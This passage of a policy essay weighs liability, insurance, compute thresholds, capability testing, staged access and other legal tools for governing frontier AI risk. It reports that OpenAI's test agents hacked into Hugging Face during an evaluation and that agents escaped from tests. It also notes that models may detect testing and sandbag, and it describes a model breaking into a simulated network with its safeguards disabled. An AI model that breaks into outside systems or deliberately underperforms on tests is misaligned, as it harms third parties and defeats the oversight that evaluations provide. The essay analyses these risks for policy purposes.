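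Insurance is also unlikely to work if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause, as a comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out. Those companies would have little reason to buy insurance or care about its price.

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

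This might not be bad for safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes how insurers became nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s and precautions such as a second login step then became standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also draw on cybersecurity but are more sceptical. Insurers could at least learn from thousands of ordinary break-ins, whereas they have no such record for an AI catastrophe.

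### Proof, delay and missing defendants

Even a rich developer escapes liability if victims cannot prove their case. In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness, not just the model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who should be liable, and proposes that developers keep much fuller safety records.

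Ramakrishnan is less worried about causation, because judges often relax the requirement to prove it when a defendant has clearly been careless. They did this on a large scale for people with cancer from asbestos, who could rarely show whose asbestos had made them ill. But in those cases the manufacturers were at least known.

After a cyberattack, the victims may not know that the attacker used AI. If the attacker used a model on the developer's computers, the developer may have logs of the conversation. If the attacker ran a copy of open weights, probably nobody has logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer who fears lawsuits a reason to release open weights, the riskier option. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury might find the release itself careless, but nothing offsets it under strict liability.

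The publisher of the weights may also be a university, a foreign company or a group of volunteers with little money. Victims might then have no one worth suing, even if the attack were traced perfectly. Product liability may not help, because it applies to people who sell or distribute products commercially, and many publishers give their weights away.

Product liability also does not cover most harm that a model causes before its release, such as damage by a stolen model or one that the developer is still using internally. Negligence law covers such harm, so California or Hugging Face could in principle sue a company for negligence if its test agents attack outsiders.

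Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. *Garcia* settled almost two years after Sewell Setzer's death, without a verdict. A developer may replace its model several times before the courts clarify what counts as reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan thinks the most troubling effect of liability is that it may discourage developers from investigating risks, because doing so creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to show that they knew of a danger. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had never hired such evaluators. But he doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote that strict regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He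 now thinks the law must require developers to investigate risks and have independent parties check their work before harm occurs.

Other specialists share his interest in getting companies to look for risks. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts doubted most of them and preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But they answered in early 2025, before models could do most of the hacking that now worries governments.

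Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulators take over. He sees the central problem as developers imposing risks on other people, and liability makes them pay for doing so. But he accepts, in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability cannot ensure enough safety research, because a company that makes a useful discovery cannot capture all the benefit when its competitors use it too.

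### Have lawsuits changed what companies do?

Some AI companies have changed their products after families sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, and about a month later, in September 2025, the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. In November 2025, while suits by several families were pending, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Ramakrishnan reports that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of serious distress.

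The timing suggests that the suits mattered but does not prove it. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them in October, and newspapers were covering the deaths throughout.

The suits also include allegations about how companies make decisions. Raine's parents say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If such a case reaches trial, the public may learn things about safety testing that no disclosure law requires a company to publish.

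Older industries offer better evidence, some of it encouraging. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers have uncovered defects that led to car recalls, and several studies showing that companies fear harm to their reputations more than having to pay damages. Liability can also deter too much. Before Congress limited the suits, vaccine makers faced so many claims that some probably stopped making useful vaccines.

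All this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough for companies to learn from them. A developer that has paid claims over several suicides has good reason to improve how its chatbot talks to teenagers, but those claims do not necessarily give it more reason to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, since no lawsuits have arisen from that kind of help.

### Enforcing rules on use

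Use rules work best against businesses that are publicly known and have something to lose. A bank that breaks a rule on AI lending cannot easily disappear, and officials can examine its records even if rejected applicants never knew the bank had used software to assess them. The threat of a penalty can also work quickly, without a victim first having to win a damages suit, as it did when xAI restricted Grok's editing features in Minnesota.

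A criminal who uses AI is much harder to deter. Suppose he expects to steal $100,000 and has a 1 in 50 chance of being convicted. To deter him, the punishment would have to be as bad for him as losing $5 million. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the chance of escaping a suit from insolvency. An insolvent defendant pays only up to a fixed limit, while one who may never be sued discounts every penalty by his chance of escaping. Both problems often apply to hackers, who are hard to find and have little money to pay victims. The threat of prison deters some hackers, but not those in countries that won't extradite them.

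AI may also make attacks cheap enough for many more people to try. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50.

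The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not show that a customer could do the same to a real company with the public version, though it does show how much depends on the safeguards. A law that punishes only the hacker does not require the developer to have safeguards, while negligence law at least exposes a developer with careless safeguards to liability.

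Developers cannot keep safeguards in place on open-weight models. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. The institute cautioned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. If they do, anyone with enough computing power will have similar abilities, no company will be able to refuse their requests, and the police will have to find each attacker separately.

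AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. Nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to break into Hugging Face, and laws against hacking generally punish people who meant to gain access. A legislature could instead make a company legally responsible for whatever its agents do, including during tests. But that rule would regulate more than a particular use, because the company would have to control its models for every purpose, starting before their release.

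## How far do limits on development and release reduce the risk?

Liability and use rules deter poorly when the harm would bankrupt the company or when nobody can find the attacker. Limits on development and release rely less on deterrence because they can apply before anyone gets hurt. If a model could help an amateur spread a dangerous virus, keeping the model from the public might prevent deaths that no court could reverse. Acting before release matters just as much for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies afterward.

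Some dangers arise before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Companies also keep their strongest models unreleased for a while. Charts that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Only a rule on training or internal use reaches such a model, because rules on customers' conduct and bans on release leave the company free to build it and use it internally.

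Legislators have four main tools for setting these limits.

| Tool | What triggers it | Who checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A training run passes a set number of operations | The developer counts, and a regulator can inspect its records | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computing power |
| Capability test | A model performs a dangerous task in testing | The developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute | Testers miss an ability, or the model hides it |
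| Staged access | The developer wants to let more people use the model | The developer, sometimes with an agency | Outsiders steal the weights or copy the model's abilities, while some defenders go without |
| Release ban | A model meets a condition written into the law | An agency or a court | Someone beyond the law's reach publishes an equivalent model |

### Compute thresholds and efficiency

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, and nobody has to judge the finished model. But the threshold measures danger only as long as more computing power means more ability, and that relationship changes as engineers find better training methods.

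Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it changes. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then described a model's capability, C, with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in training, k is how much capability grows with more operations, and b is the quality of the training methods. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. If C stays the same, log F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. The logarithms are natural, so F can fall by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

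At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations needs only about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 36) two years later. A developer could then match the capability of a model that SB 53 covers today with less than 3 percent of the computing power at which the law applies.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families imply that efficiency improves four- or fivefold a year, while the newest implies about twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted but kept. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold.

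| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years for a result that first took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Never |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The last column also shows how much time a legislature gains by lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. On the central estimate, it would have to lower the threshold again after 15 months.

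Improving hardware makes the problem worse for any rule based on cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 7.8 a year. A training run that cost $100 million, the amount in SB 1047, would cost about $1.6 million two years later.

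The 10^26 threshold already seems to miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A reply to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Because SB 53 applies its duties model by model, a company with one model above the threshold owes no release report on a smaller model below it that is nearly as capable.

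McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. That is doubtful, since he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computing power other developers use. A likelier reason is SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which broadly requires a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's page *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which also covers SB 53, concludes that the break-in probably did not qualify. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the same. A lower compute threshold would not have made the break-in reportable.

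### Where to set the threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most of its rivals. David Sacks objected that this threshold is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use and would raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

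Forecasts support Sacks's point about the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations in training by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

A fixed threshold therefore gets worse in two ways. It covers more ordinary models as companies buy more chips, while models below it gain abilities that once required an enormous training run. Raising the threshold exempts more ordinary models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both. An exemption for companies with little revenue, like the $500 million test for SB 53's heavier duties, would answer most of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous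 model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however little computing power it took to train. Each lab would commit not to train a model to a loss below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for one measure among several.

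Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more dangerous.

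Any limit on computing power also requires someone to verify how much companies use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, so that auditors can see how much of its computing power goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent when the company slows down. They concede that a company determined to cheat could evade the basic version, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

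### Capability tests

Testing a model's abilities measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. If a law bars the release of models that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, a small, efficient model with that ability would fail the test, as would a large one.

A test can miss a rare success. A model that fails all 300 test attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of 1 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. They might also write better prompts than the testers did, or connect the model to tools that the testers never tried.

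Some models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. LawAI suggests that developers tell California about any evidence of this, including evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model does this, a reassuring test result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

Even good tests soon become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". When a model completes every task in a test, the result no longer shows how much more it can do. A statute that names exact tests is the safest against a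 vagueness challenge, but it may be out of date within a year. A legislature could let an agency update the tests, but that would give officials more discretion.

The choice of evaluator matters too. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, with unusually good access to the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them against that evidence. A government agency with a legal right to the evidence could use it when deciding whether to allow a release, even if the agency kept the details secret.

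Testing before release may also come too late, because a model can cause harm while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a law that required more testing without rules on containment could increase this risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, do little about this because they rely mainly on disclosure. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard and does not specify what a report on internal use must cover, so a company could comply with a vague summary.

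### Staged access and its costs

Under staged access, a developer lets a few trusted testers use a model, then a wider group of customers, and perhaps eventually publishes the weights. At each stage, the developer watches for misuse and can stop or return to an earlier one. The government can also require staged access, as the Commerce Department did for a few days in June when it let only certain partners use Mythos 5.

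Limits on development and release reduce risk mainly by giving defenders time. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix them or a criminal exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability. If that gap persists and nobody steals the model, staged access could give defenders roughly that long to repair their systems before attackers have something similar. Defenders would have less time if the gap shrank.

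Someone also has to choose which defenders get access. A list of trusted partners will probably include a large bank but may leave out a small clinic or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program. A rule based on nationality excludes even more of the people needed for defense. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born. They exaggerate when they say that the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out most of the labs' own engineers, since many foreign-born people are citizens or permanent residents. But the order did cover some of the people who build safeguards.

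A ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would also limit outside research. Researchers can learn some things by asking a model questions, but they need its weights to study its internal workings. Under a ban, only the developers and anyone they invited could do that research. A legislature could reduce this loss by giving approved researchers secure access, though that would protect the weights less well than keeping them entirely inside one company.

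### Open weights and foreign developers

A release ban protects the public only while nobody else publishes a similar model. The day after Commerce restricted Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as evidence that denying foreigners access to American models fails. They add that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024. In 2026 they made up about 61 percent of use among its top models.

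This evidence shows that American restrictions leave customers with alternatives, but it shows less about how they affect danger. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order gave it a chance to market the model, not a reason to build it. OpenRouter's customers also care about price, so a popular model is not necessarily the best at hacking or biology. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that China narrowed the gap despite American limits on chip sales, but nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with all the chips they wanted.

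In LawAI's more careful version of the objection to American limits, if only American companies stopped, Chinese developers would catch up and then pass them, and the danger would come from Chinese models instead. This is a serious objection to a long pause in one country. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to contain models during tests, which would have helped Hugging Face regardless of what Chinese companies were doing.

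China may also be more willing to regulate than American critics assume. Its companies must pass a security assessment and file with the government before offering a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Review before release can therefore coexist with a fast-growing industry. But the completed filings don't establish that the reviews would catch a model that could help make a weapon, because the rules are also meant to control political content.

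LawAI proposes that the United States offer China equal access to chips in return for limits that both countries accept. It warns that if China expects to remain short of chips, it has little reason to agree and may concentrate on better algorithms instead. That would undermine compute thresholds, which are least effective at detecting algorithmic progress.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The competitor sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can learn skills that would have cost far more to develop independently, though it doesn't become identical to the original. A ban on publishing weights does not prevent this, because the competitor needs only ordinary access to the strong model, through one account or several thousand.

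Distillation also makes a compute threshold less accurate, because the distilled model's count omits the operations used to produce the stronger model it copies. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models when they estimated efficiency, so their sixfold figure does not account for distillation.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November one American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a crackdown on the practice. Developers can block suspicious accounts and limit how many questions a customer may ask, but slow distillation through many accounts can look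 much like ordinary use. Staged access works better against distillation because a few known partners are easier to watch than millions of users.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should focus on making society resilient instead of restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare restrictions on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and expect the AI restrictions to work much less well. Knowledge of how to train models is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance and international cooperation. They also argue that restrictions make society brittle. If a few companies control all the powerful models, one flaw or theft can affect everyone, and people who have never faced AI-assisted attacks won't have built defences against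 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the protection at the point where harm occurs. A model drafting a polite request for payment cannot distinguish a supplier from a fraudster. An email service can check the sender's address and the link, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer. These defences work whichever model wrote the message, even one run at home. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still call resilience the most neglected defence.

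The efficiency figures support much of this argument. If the computing power needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, no threshold can keep that ability rare for long, but money spent on better defences will still be useful after the restriction fails.

But defences take time to build, and limits on release can provide that time. Suppose hospitals need four months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to four months to use it against the hospitals. If the hospitals get it six months before the attackers, most of those flaws may be fixed before the attacks start. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against indefinite restrictions and much weaker against a delay of a few months.

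Resilience also depends on the kind of threat. Banks can cancel a fraudulent payment and learn from thousands of earlier ones. A single release of a new virus could start an epidemic, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Better disease monitoring would help, but it would not make publishing a model that could design such a virus safe.

The public's defences also can't replace controls inside a company. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face even though it is a technology business with its own security staff. Expecting every potential target to withstand hundreds of agents makes little sense when the company running them can isolate its test computers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to ordinary security of that kind. They disagree with supporters of release limits mostly about how fast dangerous abilities spread compared with how fast the rest of society can adapt.

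### The European Union's powers

The European Union can order a model off the market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models with similar capabilities. Developers of these models must assess the risks, test the models against attacks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

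The power to designate smaller models partly solves the efficiency problem, if officials notice a dangerous model in time. But the Act does not require approval before release. The Commission can make a company stop offering a model through its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded. A developer might still hesitate to publish weights if it expected to lose its European customers.

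The Act's reach inside companies is less certain, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests that agents escaped from. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, which may test that argument. The Commission appears not to have used its power to restrict market access so far, so claims about how that power affects developers are mostly predictions.

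### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies also promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

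On paper, that promise about hacking addresses the Hugging Face incident better than SB 53 does, because it applies regardless of whether anyone died or how many operations a training run took. A voluntary agreement also takes effect without years of litigation. But it gives no official legal power to stop a training run or a release, and it does not bind companies that have not signed. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution. Basu (2026) summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

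The accord could still have some legal force if a company falsely advertised that it was keeping its promises, which is close to what California alleges about OpenAI's earlier statements on safety. Reuters reported in December that, under the accord, the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. As with METR's work at Anthropic, the value of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

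### What is known about the effects

There is no good evidence yet that any of these limits has made a catastrophe less likely. The European powers are four months old, and the accord's first deadlines have not arrived. The clearest result so far comes from the Fable order, which showed that the government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours. The order also cut off people who were using the model for defence. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it did not lead to a mandatory report on the year's best-known AI accident.

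Researchers could compare how often agents escape from tests, or how long a developer takes to notice, before and after the developer adopts new controls. They cannot wait until there are catastrophes to count. Some of the necessary data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The company also says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If other developers published the same measurements, regulators could at least see whether a new rule had changed anything inside the labs.
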